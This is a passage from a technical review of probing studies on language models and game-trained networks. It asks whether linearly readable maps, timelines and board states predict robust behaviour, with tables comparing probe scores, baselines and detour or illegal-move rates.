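Gurnee and Tegmark also found that asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before it lowered them more than they expected. Writing the names in capitals lowered the scores somewhat. Scores for names alone may therefore overestimate how well a probe works on names in unusual text.

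### Stored facts and changing states

A network has to work out a chess position from the moves so far, because each move changes it. The coordinates of Los Angeles are the same in every text, so a model stores them in its weights during training and retrieves them when it processes the name.

A map in the activations therefore cannot predict the kind of robustness tested in the board games, because there are no legal moves to count and no long sequence of events to track. At most, a map that a probe can read should predict how well the model answers questions about distance and direction, and a timeline should predict how well it puts events in order. Tests on unfamiliar inputs would use unusual wordings, or pairs of places that people rarely compare in writing. Gurnee and Tegmark call these representations ingredients of a world model, but say that they are not themselves a dynamic causal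 model.

General language models can also represent spatial states that change. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested models on "spatial program execution". Replacing middle-layer activations with those for a different spatial state shifted the output towards the path that fitted the new state. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the last layers. This is much more like the edits to Othello boards than like looking up a city's location.

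### Does the probe read positions or countries?

A probe can produce a good map even if the model does not represent where countries lie. Suppose the activations contain a feature $c_j$ for each country $j$, equal to 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then compute

$$\text{latitude} = \sum_j \ell_j c_j,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the average latitude of country $j$. It would put every place at the centre of the right country, but it would have learned the values of $\ell_j$ from its own training labels.

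Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested for it by training the probe with one block of data left out at a time, such as a country, a US state or a century. In a separate test they left out a whole type of entity, for example all natural landmarks. For each name, they measured the share of other names whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give 0.5. These are the results for the largest model.

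| Dataset | Block included in training | Block left out | Type included in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

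The probe usually placed a country left out of its training data in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that features for larger regions could have the same effect. A probe trained without Portugal could still place it roughly if the activations mark it as southern European.

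The probes did much better on dates, but that test is also easier. When one decade is left out, the probe's training data usually still includes examples from the decades before and after it.

### Maps made from word associations

Records of which words appear together can also produce rough maps. Neighbouring places share languages, institutions and weather, and people who lived at the same time share events and vocabulary. One of Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines describes "socially distanced" pilgrims arriving in Mecca, which makes the year easy to guess. About a quarter of the place names in their world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

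Researchers were recovering geography from text before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan showed in *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009) that latent semantic analysis, which compares words by the passages they occur in, recovers the relative locations of cities. Louwerse and Benesh (2012) extended the approach to Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*.

Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that the largest language model in the most similar study had 345 million parameters. But they did not try the simpler methods on their datasets, which were much larger.

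Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to static word embeddings for the world places and historical figures. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

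Averaging word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The next table covers the places and people that have such a vector.

| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | $R^2$, year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
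| Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Much of what the probes recover is therefore available from word associations alone. On the measure that *How High Is 0.6?* applied to Othello, Llama-2-7B closes about half of the gap between the article vectors' score and a perfect score for coordinates, but only a tenth for year of death. This baseline is demanding because the article vectors are already matched to the right place or person, while the model has to work out the match from the name.

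Barenholtz argues that most of the model's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Knowing only the country would give an $R^2$ of 0.96 or 0.97. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every source predicted worse than a constant guess. When whole periods were left out, the two language models kept a small advantage on year of death, with $R^2$ values of 0.11 and 0.19, while the $R^2$ for the static vectors fell below zero.

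The language models may contain more local geography than these figures suggest. The correlation of 0.35 comes from a probe trained on the whole world, which reduces its error most by placing countries correctly. Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that the country could predict, and a new probe ordered places within countries better, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the same model scored 0.80 on US places alone, although features for individual states could explain much of that score.

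Barenholtz also says that the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. They do on $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. The two measures can disagree because $R^2$ is based on squared errors, which give most weight to the largest misses. The median error is usually more useful for a question about two particular cities.

A model could still use a map that comes from word associations to answer questions correctly, such as whether one city is north of another. But Barenholtz's results show that the probe scores alone don't support the conclusion that the model has more than associations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, makes that inference when it says that the organisation of Gurnee and Tegmark's maps suggests more than "mere statistical associations".

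*Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan, 2024) probed Llama-2 for the positions of 117 parts of the body. The linear probes missed by 6.9 to 8.3 units on average, compared with 20.7 for a baseline that copied the position of the landmark with the most similar name. Word embeddings would be a harder baseline to beat. Some of the prompts asked for a landmark's position, but the study only read the activations and did not check Llama-2's answers, so it does not show whether the probed positions predict them.

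### How the shape of these representations is now described

A standard linear probe looks for a single direction along which the activations change steadily with the date. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, asks what else about the date a weighted sum can recover. The starting assumption is that an activation vector is a sum,

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta,$$

where $\phi(z)$ depends only on the date $z$ and $\eta$ contains everything else about the song or film. As $z$ runs from 1950 to 2020, $\phi(z)$ traces a curve, which may bend through several dimensions. For places, $z$ has two coordinates and $\phi(z)$ forms a sheet. Mathematicians call such curves and sheets manifolds.

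Modell's method finds the curve by choosing a function of the date and a probe for it at the same time:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ penalises functions that wiggle, and a further condition fixes the scale of $f$ so that it can't shrink to zero. The method then looks for another function that is uncorrelated with the ones already found, and so on. A regression finds the direction $u_k$ that belongs to each function $f_k$, and together they give the curve

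$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z).$$

In Llama-2-7B, the function of the release date that was easiest to predict from the activations was almost exactly the date itself, as Gurnee and Tegmark's probe had assumed. But the activations also predicted other functions of the date. After Modell rotated the leading five to make them easier to interpret, they roughly picked out decades, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. For US places, many of the leading 32 functions picked out individual states, and one function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

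These results suggest something between a smooth map and a list of regions. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed that the model might represent a place this way, by combining nearby reference points at several scales. A curved sheet would make Barenholtz's test, which leaves out continents, harder to interpret, because a linear probe fitted to the other continents extends their directions in a straight line. It could miss the omitted continent even if the model's map were complete.

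### Changing the encoded date or place

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. One neuron's activation in Llama-2-7B correlated with release dates at 0.77. When they fixed this neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. This shows that the neuron can affect an answer about a date, but testing three famous works doesn't show how general the effect is.

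For neurons that respond to places, they only set the activation to zero and listed the ten contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most. For one of these neurons, the correct next word in five of the ten contexts was "Europe". In the worst case, a sentence about Mount Etna, the probability of that word fell to about a seventh of its former value. The neuron clearly affects this prediction, but making it requires only knowing which continent Etna is in.

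Modell tested dates on a larger scale, with 1,400 songs, films and books. The intervention added the point on the curve for a target year to the activations at the last token of the title,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\hat\phi(z),$$

with $\alpha = 100$. Modell then measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target. The edits had some success, which depended heavily on the target year. They worked best in layers 8 to 14, lost most of their effect after layer 15 and had none from layer 20, although the date remained readable there. By that depth, the later tokens have probably already picked up the date from the title. The model still gave a valid year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the edits did not simply disrupt it.

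As with the edited boards, a strong edit shows that the encoded date can affect the model's answer, but not how much the answer depends on that date without the edit.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to establish the same for places. They asked GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to complete sentences saying which country a city is in. As the model ran, they changed the activations at the city's name in 80 small steps, so that a probe placed the city closer to its true location or farther from it. Moving the probe's placement farther away reduced the share of correct answers by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while moving it closer raised the share by 0.18 percentage points.

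Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already close to its best performance, so better positions could not help much. But if a fall of 0.50 brought the share to nearly zero, the model must already have been wrong about roughly half of the cities. If wrong positions had caused those errors, correcting the positions should have fixed many of them. The errors probably had other causes, or the model named the country without using the position the probe found.

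The large fall is hard to interpret because the two edits can differ greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the true location multiplies the remaining error by $1-c$, and each step away multiplies it by $1+c$, where $c$ depends on the step size. If $c$ were 0.1, 80 steps away would make the error about 2,000 times as large. Activations that far from their normal range could spoil almost any answer.

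In a related test, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving Tokyo's encoded position towards Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer. Features for countries or continents could produce the same pattern without any coordinates. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that Chen and colleagues evaluated only interventions on the match with real-world spatial structure. Their experiments therefore don't compare this structure with others that might explain the effects.

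### Probes and answers for the same places

Few studies compare a model's map with its answers about the same places. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't ask their models about distances or directions, and Barenholtz deliberately left behaviour out of his comparison.

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) come closer to answering this question in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*. They asked models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters whether one British electoral ward is north of, close to or bordering another, and fitted linear probes to the models' activations on the same questions. They counted an answer as consistent only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly. This check is useful because a model that always said "yes" would get half of these questions right but have a consistency of zero.

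The models had moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions and low consistency on yes/no questions. The probes still generalised well in most models, including to regions left out of the probes' training. However, the probes tested whether the models represent concepts such as direction and distance in a general way, not whether they encode where each ward lies.

Radouane and colleagues also added measurements to the questions, and sometimes the distance at which "close" becomes "far". This did not improve the answers, so missing geographical knowledge can't be the only cause of the errors. A more accurate internal map might not have helped either.

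Even with a perfect map, answering a question about distance takes a further calculation. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) probed its models for the coordinates of places and also tested the distances and directions they predicted for new pairs. A linear probe that tried to read the distance from the activations for both places reached an $R^2$ of only 0.20. This doesn't mean that the positions were missing, because the distance between two points on a flat map is

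$$d = \sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (y_1-y_2)^2},$$

and no weighted sum of the four coordinates equals this. The model has to do the calculation itself, and a probe for coordinates does not test whether it can.

A model that recalls places well can't necessarily describe places it wasn't trained on. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, then tested them on those locations and in areas withheld from training. Models that received the coordinates as ordinary text were best at recalling the training descriptions. Models that received a continuous encoding of the location did better in the withheld areas, and probes suggested that their activations were also more spatially organised. Here, the more map-like representation went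 with better answers about unfamiliar places. But Chu and colleagues had changed the model's input to encourage such a representation, so the result does not show that a map found in an ordinary model would also predict better answers about unfamiliar places.

A model can also state a location far more precisely than a probe would suggest. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) repeatedly asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for the coordinates of one landmark, and the average answer was about 316 metres too far north. The median error of the probe on Llama-2-7B was 758 kilometres. These figures come from different models, and the first covers a single landmark. Still, a model may well have memorised the coordinates of famous places as strings of digits, in which case it could answer correctly without using the map that a probe reads.

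### From kilometres to city pairs

The error of 758 kilometres can be turned into a prediction about which of two cities the probe would place farther north. Suppose that the errors to the north and to the east are independent and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Half of the total errors are then smaller than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2}$, so

$$\sigma = \frac{758}{\sqrt{2\ln 2}} \approx 644 \text{ km}.$$

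For two cities with independent errors, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of $644\sqrt{2}$, or about 910 kilometres. If one city lies $D$ kilometres farther north than the other, the probe puts them in the right order with probability $\Phi(D/910)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Northern and southern city | North–south distance (km) | Probability of the right order (%) |
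|---|---|---|
| Rome, New York | 130 | 56 |
| London, Paris | 295 | 63 |
| Paris, Madrid | 940 | 85 |
| Berlin, Rome | 1,180 | 90 |
| Stockholm, Rome | 1,940 | 98 |

By this estimate, the probe would do little better than chance at telling whether Rome or New York is farther north, and it would often place Paris north of London. The same calculation for years of death, where the median error is 84 years, gives a 58% chance of putting Mozart and Beethoven, who died 36 years apart, in the right order. The chance reaches 90% when two people died about 225 years apart.

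These figures are probably too low for famous cities and people, since the median also covers many obscure ones. The probe may also make similar errors for neighbouring cities. If it places all of western Europe too far north, it still places London north of Paris.

The estimate describes the probe, and Llama-2-7B could do better or worse when asked. It may have learned directly from a sentence that Rome is north of New York, or it may fail to compare two positions that it represents correctly. To find out, a researcher could ask the model about several thousand pairs of places and see whether its errors are mostly on pairs that the probe also orders wrongly. The researcher should compare pairs that are equally far apart and equally well known, because the model and the probe are both likely to do badly on close or obscure pairs, even if the model doesn't use the map.

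## Under what conditions do a readable state and robust behaviour go together?

Researchers have run both probes and detour tests on five of the networks described so far, two trained on Othello and three on taxi routes. The Othello scores below are for Li, Hopkins and colleagues' nonlinear probes at each network's best layer, and the taxi scores are for Vafa and colleagues' linear probes at the last layer. In the detour test, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

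| Network | What the probe reads | Untrained network (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Valid games or routes with detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | Contents of a square | 74 | 90.6 | 5 |
| Othello, random games | Contents of a square | 74 | 98.3 | 97 |
| Taxi, shortest paths | Current intersection | 10 | 91 | 8 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | Current intersection | 10 | 92 | 3 |
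| Taxi, random walks | Current intersection | 10 | 99 | 100 |

In both domains, the network with the highest probe score also handled detours best. Probe scores are less reliable for ordering the weaker taxi networks. The one trained on noisy shortest paths has a slightly better probe score than the one trained on shortest paths, but completed fewer routes. The five-point difference in the table could be due to chance. With a 1% probability of a detour, however, the first completed 52% of routes and the second 69%, each with a standard error of five points, so the probe scores probably rank these two networks in the wrong order.

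The probe scores also understate the gaps in behaviour, partly because they average over individual readings, whereas one illegal move makes a whole route fail. A network that errs on 6.4% of moves completes about 8% of 38-move routes, and one that errs on 0.1% completes 96%.

No single probe score separates robust networks from fragile ones. On a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, the shortest-path network scores 0.90 and completes 8% of its routes, while the Othello network trained on random games scores 0.93 and completes 97% of its games. The Othello score averages over 64 squares, most of which don't matter for a given move, but every taxi move depends on the one location the probe reads. The table covers only five networks and two kinds of probe, which is too few to support a more precise rule.

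### Ranking 24 chess networks

Balogh and Jelasity report a board-probe accuracy for each of their 24 chess networks, which allows a larger test. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two rankings agree. We rank the networks by probe accuracy and by the share of games in which they failed, give tied networks their average rank, and compute the ordinary correlation of the two sets of ranks:

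$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(r_{\text{probe}},\, r_{\text{fail}})}{\sigma(r_{\text{probe}})\,\sigma(r_{\text{fail}})}.$$

A value of −1 means that a network with a more accurate probe always fails less often. The table gives correlations calculated this way from the published figures. It also ranks the networks by two measures that need no probe, their legal-move rate on ordinary test games and the number of games they were trained on. The second column uses failures against random play, and all the others use failures against the illegal-reply opponent.

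| Networks | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy (random opponent) | Legal-move rate | Number of training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | −0.53 | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.87 |
| Next-move objective | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.81 | −0.94 |
| All-moves objective | −0.84 | −0.60 | −0.93 | −1.00 |
| Next-move, with joint probe | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.90 |
| All-moves, with joint probe | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.81 | −0.94 |

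Among networks trained with the same objective, those with a more readable board tend to fail less often. But the number of training games predicts which networks fail less often about as well, and across all 24 networks it predicts this much better. The probe score may therefore add little to what the amount of training data already predicts about robustness.

The correlation across all 24 networks is weaker because training with a joint probe raised probe accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points but lowered the failure rate against the illegal-reply opponent by only 0.9 points. Comparing networks trained with and without the joint probe is the closest thing to an experiment on readability, since the training games stay the same and only the readability of the board changes much.

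The correlations within each objective are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only six networks, and unrelated ranks would give a correlation of at least 0.83, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. The four rows also share the same six datasets, so they aren't independent evidence. Sixteen of the 24 networks failed in at least 98.5% of games against the illegal-reply opponent, so some ranks depend on one or two games in a thousand.

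Finally, each probe was scored on the kind of game its network was trained on. For networks trained on 500,000 games with the next-move objective, the probes identified 90.1% of squares correctly in curated games and 84.2% in random ones. Positions in human games are more predictable, because pawns and castled kings tend to stay in familiar places, so a probe can guess more squares correctly even if the network tracks the board no better.

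### Familiar states reached by unfamiliar routes

The taxi networks help separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its kind. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had about 14 times as many training tokens as the one trained on shortest paths and was about 17 times as large, but it handled detours no better. The random-walk network had the same design as the noisy one and was trained on less than three times as many tokens, yet it handled detours far better. The amount of data alone is unlikely to explain that improvement.

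Random walks cover more of the possible situations, but a situation can mean either the current state or the moves that led to it. Suppose a detour takes a car one block off its route. Another training route may well start at the new intersection and end at the same destination, so the state can be familiar. But the list of moves that led there is new to a model trained on shortest paths, because no shortest path contains a pointless turn.

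A network that worked out the location correctly from any list of moves would be unaffected. But a network trained on shortest paths could do well in training without this ability. For instance, it might choose a whole route from the origin and destination and then follow it, tracking only how far along it is. Nobody has shown that the taxi networks do this. In a random walk, the origin and destination do not determine most of the turns, so the network has to work out which streets are available next from the turns already made.

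In Othello, the effects of the kind and amount of data are harder to separate, because the random set contained almost 180 times as many games as the championship training set. Random games are not enough by themselves, since the models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on only 20,000 of them chose an illegal move at least 24% of the time, far more often than the championship network of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. An informative comparison would use equal numbers of random and championship games.

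### When training hardly separates illegal moves from bad ones

Let $P(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the training games continue with move $a$ after the moves $s$, and $M(a \mid s)$ the probability the network gives it. The network's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

$$\sum_a P(a \mid s)\,\ln \frac{P(a \mid s)}{M(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose people play a certain legal blunder once in every 100,000 chances. If the network gives it a probability of one in a million, as though it were illegal, the loss rises by only about 0.000014. In a random game with 30 legal moves, giving one of them the same probability raises the loss by about 0.31, more than 20,000 times as much. Next-move training on random games therefore gives the network a strong signal about which moves are legal, whereas training on curated games gives it almost no signal about legal moves that people avoid.

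The all-moves objective, which spreads probability over the legal options, should therefore help on curated games and make little difference on random ones. The next table shows whether it does on Balogh and Jelasity's three largest datasets. It gives illegal moves per 100 moves by the network, first on test games like those in training and then against an opponent that plays random legal moves. The second figure is based on the same assumption as before, that the network makes half the moves after the opening.

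| Training games | Objective | Familiar test games | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million | Next-move | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Random, 10 million | All-moves | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | Next-move | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | All-moves | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Lichess, 16 million | Next-move | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Lichess, 16 million | All-moves | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The prediction holds on familiar games. The all-moves objective cut illegal moves by more than half for the Stockfish games and by a factor of about seven for the Lichess games, but made no real difference for the random games.

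The all-moves objective also helped the Lichess network recognise when a game is over. The network predicted the end at the right point, and nowhere earlier, in 61% of games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, up from 31%. For the network trained on 10 million random games, the share rose only from 68% to 70%. The improvement depends on having enough data, since the two Millionbase networks trained with this objective never got the ending right. About 94% of Millionbase games stop before the rules end them, so there are few real endings to learn from.

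But against a random opponent, the all-moves version of the Lichess network makes slightly more illegal moves than the next-move version. The all-moves objective changes what the network learns about each position in the training games, but it doesn't add new positions. A network can learn every legal move in 16 million human games and still have seen very few of the positions that random play produces.

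### Why curated chess games seemed to work better

Random data produced much more robust networks in Othello and navigation, but seemed to produce less robust ones in chess. With the next-move objective, the Lichess network failed in 10.7% of games against a random opponent, compared with 67.3% for the network trained on 10 million random games.

Most of this conflict comes from counting failed games, which include false endings and games that ran too long. The two networks made 0.19 and 0.17 illegal moves per 100 moves, so they followed the rules about equally well.

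The comparison also favours the Lichess network because it learned from 16 million games instead of 10 million, and all its test games began with openings from its own training data. When each network was trained on 500,000 games, the one trained on curated games made about 2.2 illegal moves per 100 against the random opponent, and the one trained on random games made about 1.5. Training on random games therefore helped somewhat in chess too, at least against random play. The Lichess network's failure rate rose sharply when the tests used random openings instead of familiar ones.

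Still, no chess network trained on random games was as reliable as the Othello network trained on random games. Chess probably needs far more random games. Whether an Othello move is legal depends only on the lines of discs running out from one square, and the same lines recur in many games. Whether a chess move is legal may depend on a pin, a check or an earlier king move, and many of the relevant combinations are rare in random play.

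The domains also differ in sequence length. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, and the taxi tests used only routes of fewer than 100 moves, the same limit as in training, so neither domain tested sequences longer than those in training. In chess, the random training games average 97 moves and the Lichess games 70. Against a random opponent, the Lichess network with the all-moves objective played games of about 142 moves, counting the opening, which is twice its training average. The network trained on random games with the next-move objective played games of about 117 moves, only a fifth longer than its training average. Random play therefore appears difficult partly because the games are long.

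### Does a network keep only what its next prediction needs?

Two different Othello boards can have the same legal next moves. A network that distinguished boards only when their legal moves differ would record the board incompletely but still make only legal next moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper by Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan, tests whether trained networks group boards this way.

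Their method looks at how a network learns a new task from a few examples. They assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every board, so that all move lists leading to the same board share a label. They then train the network further on 100 labelled move lists and record its answers on other lists. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer for move list $x$ after training on labels $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board it leads to, the two scores are based on

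$$\text{respect} = \Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr],$$

$$\text{distinguish} = 1-\Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr].$$

Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They resemble the compression and distinction scores but concern answers to a new task instead of predicted moves. The table compares networks trained on Othello with networks that began the new task from random weights.

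| Architecture | Respect, untrained | Respect, trained | Distinguish, untrained | Distinguish, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

All the other Othello experiments use a transformer. Learning to predict moves did not make the transformer any more likely to give the same answer for the same board. In all five architectures, learning to predict moves made the answers for different boards more alike.

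Vafa, Chang and colleagues then divided the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. Every network was significantly more likely to give matching answers when the legal moves were the same, as one would expect if it groups boards by their legal moves. The researchers also trained networks to output the board directly. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same moves as the real one, so the errors tended to be on squares that didn't affect which moves were legal.

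The results were similar in a simpler world, a line of up to five positions with moves to the left, to the right or staying put. With five positions, all the networks made only legal moves, but the transformer scored 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinction, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for the LSTM. The LSTM reads one move at a time and has to carry the current position forward, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier moves. This may be why the transformer depends less on a compact record of the state.

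However, these scores are hard to compare with probe results. The Othello test used 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board, together with their shorter beginnings, to prevent the networks from succeeding just by recognising reordered move lists. The test therefore doesn't cover the middle or end of the game. The distinction score may also be too strict, because many of these boards differ by only a few discs, and a network with a perfect record of the board could reasonably guess that similar boards have similar labels. The networks may also have been weaker than the one that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained, since the paper gives the tested networks' legal-move rate as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

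The practical argument is more convincing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained the networks on three tasks that depend on the state of the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. Networks with better scores for respect and distinction also learned these tasks better. These scores may be more informative than the legal-move rate for someone who wants to reuse a network on a new task.

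In the paper's astronomy example, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. When they searched for the formula that best fit its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. Three of the five formulas did not include distance.

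This fits the idea that networks keep the information needed for their predictions. One can extrapolate an orbit from earlier positions without calculating a force. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the mass is very hard to work out from the positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the new training data. Even so, their comparison model, which did recover Newton's law, had an easier task because it received the true masses.

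*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 post by four researchers, including Karvonen, proposes that the Othello network computes its board with many narrow rules, each covering a particular pattern of moves and discs, instead of one general procedure. If so, the network's errors should cluster in rare positions with patterns that few rules cover, and the probe should misread the squares that lead to its illegal moves.

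### What a network keeps when it has a goal

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, apply a related idea to general language models. In their task, RePlace, a text describes where objects are in a row of containers, such as a key in a bucket and a coat in a crate, and where they should end up. The model has to list the moves, grabs and puts that get them there. Each problem in the basic version takes two to six actions.

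The researchers use the theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning to distinguish the full description from three simpler versions. The most detailed of the three leaves out only facts that actions never change, such as the containers' names. It records where every object is, which is enough to predict the result of any action. A coarser version keeps only what is needed to judge how much each action helps or hinders the goal. The coarsest keeps only what is needed to choose the best next action, for example that the letter is the next object to pick up and that it is in the nearby basket.

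Separate probes look for the facts that belong to each version. Because some facts are easier to guess than others, the score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\max(x - b,\, 0)}{1-b},$$

where $x$ is the probe's F1 score and $b$ the score of random guessing.

Further training on 50,000 examples raised the share of problems Llama-2-13B solved from 3% to 88%, and the share Mistral-7B solved from 2% to 92%. Li, Cao and Cheung found that models that could do the task tended to encode the facts that mattered for the goal, and were less likely to encode the full state of the containers. Phi3-17b, which did much better than the other models without further training, showed the same pattern. Models that performed close to chance did not encode any version of the state well.

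A probe for the full state could therefore give a low score to a model that performs well. The missing facts might matter if the goal changed halfway through, but the model might still be able to work out the current state from the initial state and the actions so far, which usually remain in the text.

Li, Cao and Cheung use this distinction to reinterpret the Othello results. They argue that most of the board can be recovered from the list of legal moves, so a readable board might only show that the network has computed those moves. But with ten empty squares left, there are at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sets of legal moves, while the 54 discs could be coloured in up to $2^{54}$ ways. Even though real games can't reach all of these colourings, the legal moves at a single point this late in the game can't determine most of the colours. A probe that reads 99% of squares correctly must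 be using information beyond the next legal moves.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same Othello result and the maps in Llama-2, namely that language models develop internal representations "far richer than their token-level objective requires". The Othello evidence doesn't support this either, because the model is trained to predict every move of a game, and doing that well requires information about most of the board. A disc that has no effect on the next move may decide whether a move is legal ten moves later.

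Late in the game, each disc has fewer remaining moves to affect, so if a network keeps only what its present and future predictions need, its board should become less readable. Nanda and colleagues' probes did become less accurate towards the end, but this might be because longer games are harder to track. One could separate the two explanations by comparing probe accuracy, at the same move number, on discs that can still affect a legal move and discs that no longer can.

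In general language models, whether a state affects the output may also depend on the prompt. Some recent work studies structures that a model first encounters in its input. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), one earlier study found that models suddenly reorganise their activations to reflect such a structure as the input gets longer, while another argued that models may be unable to use the result in later predictions. The paper claims in its title that a few worked examples in the prompt bring out this use. If that holds up, a probe could find the same state with and without the examples, and only testing the model's answers would show whether the model uses it.
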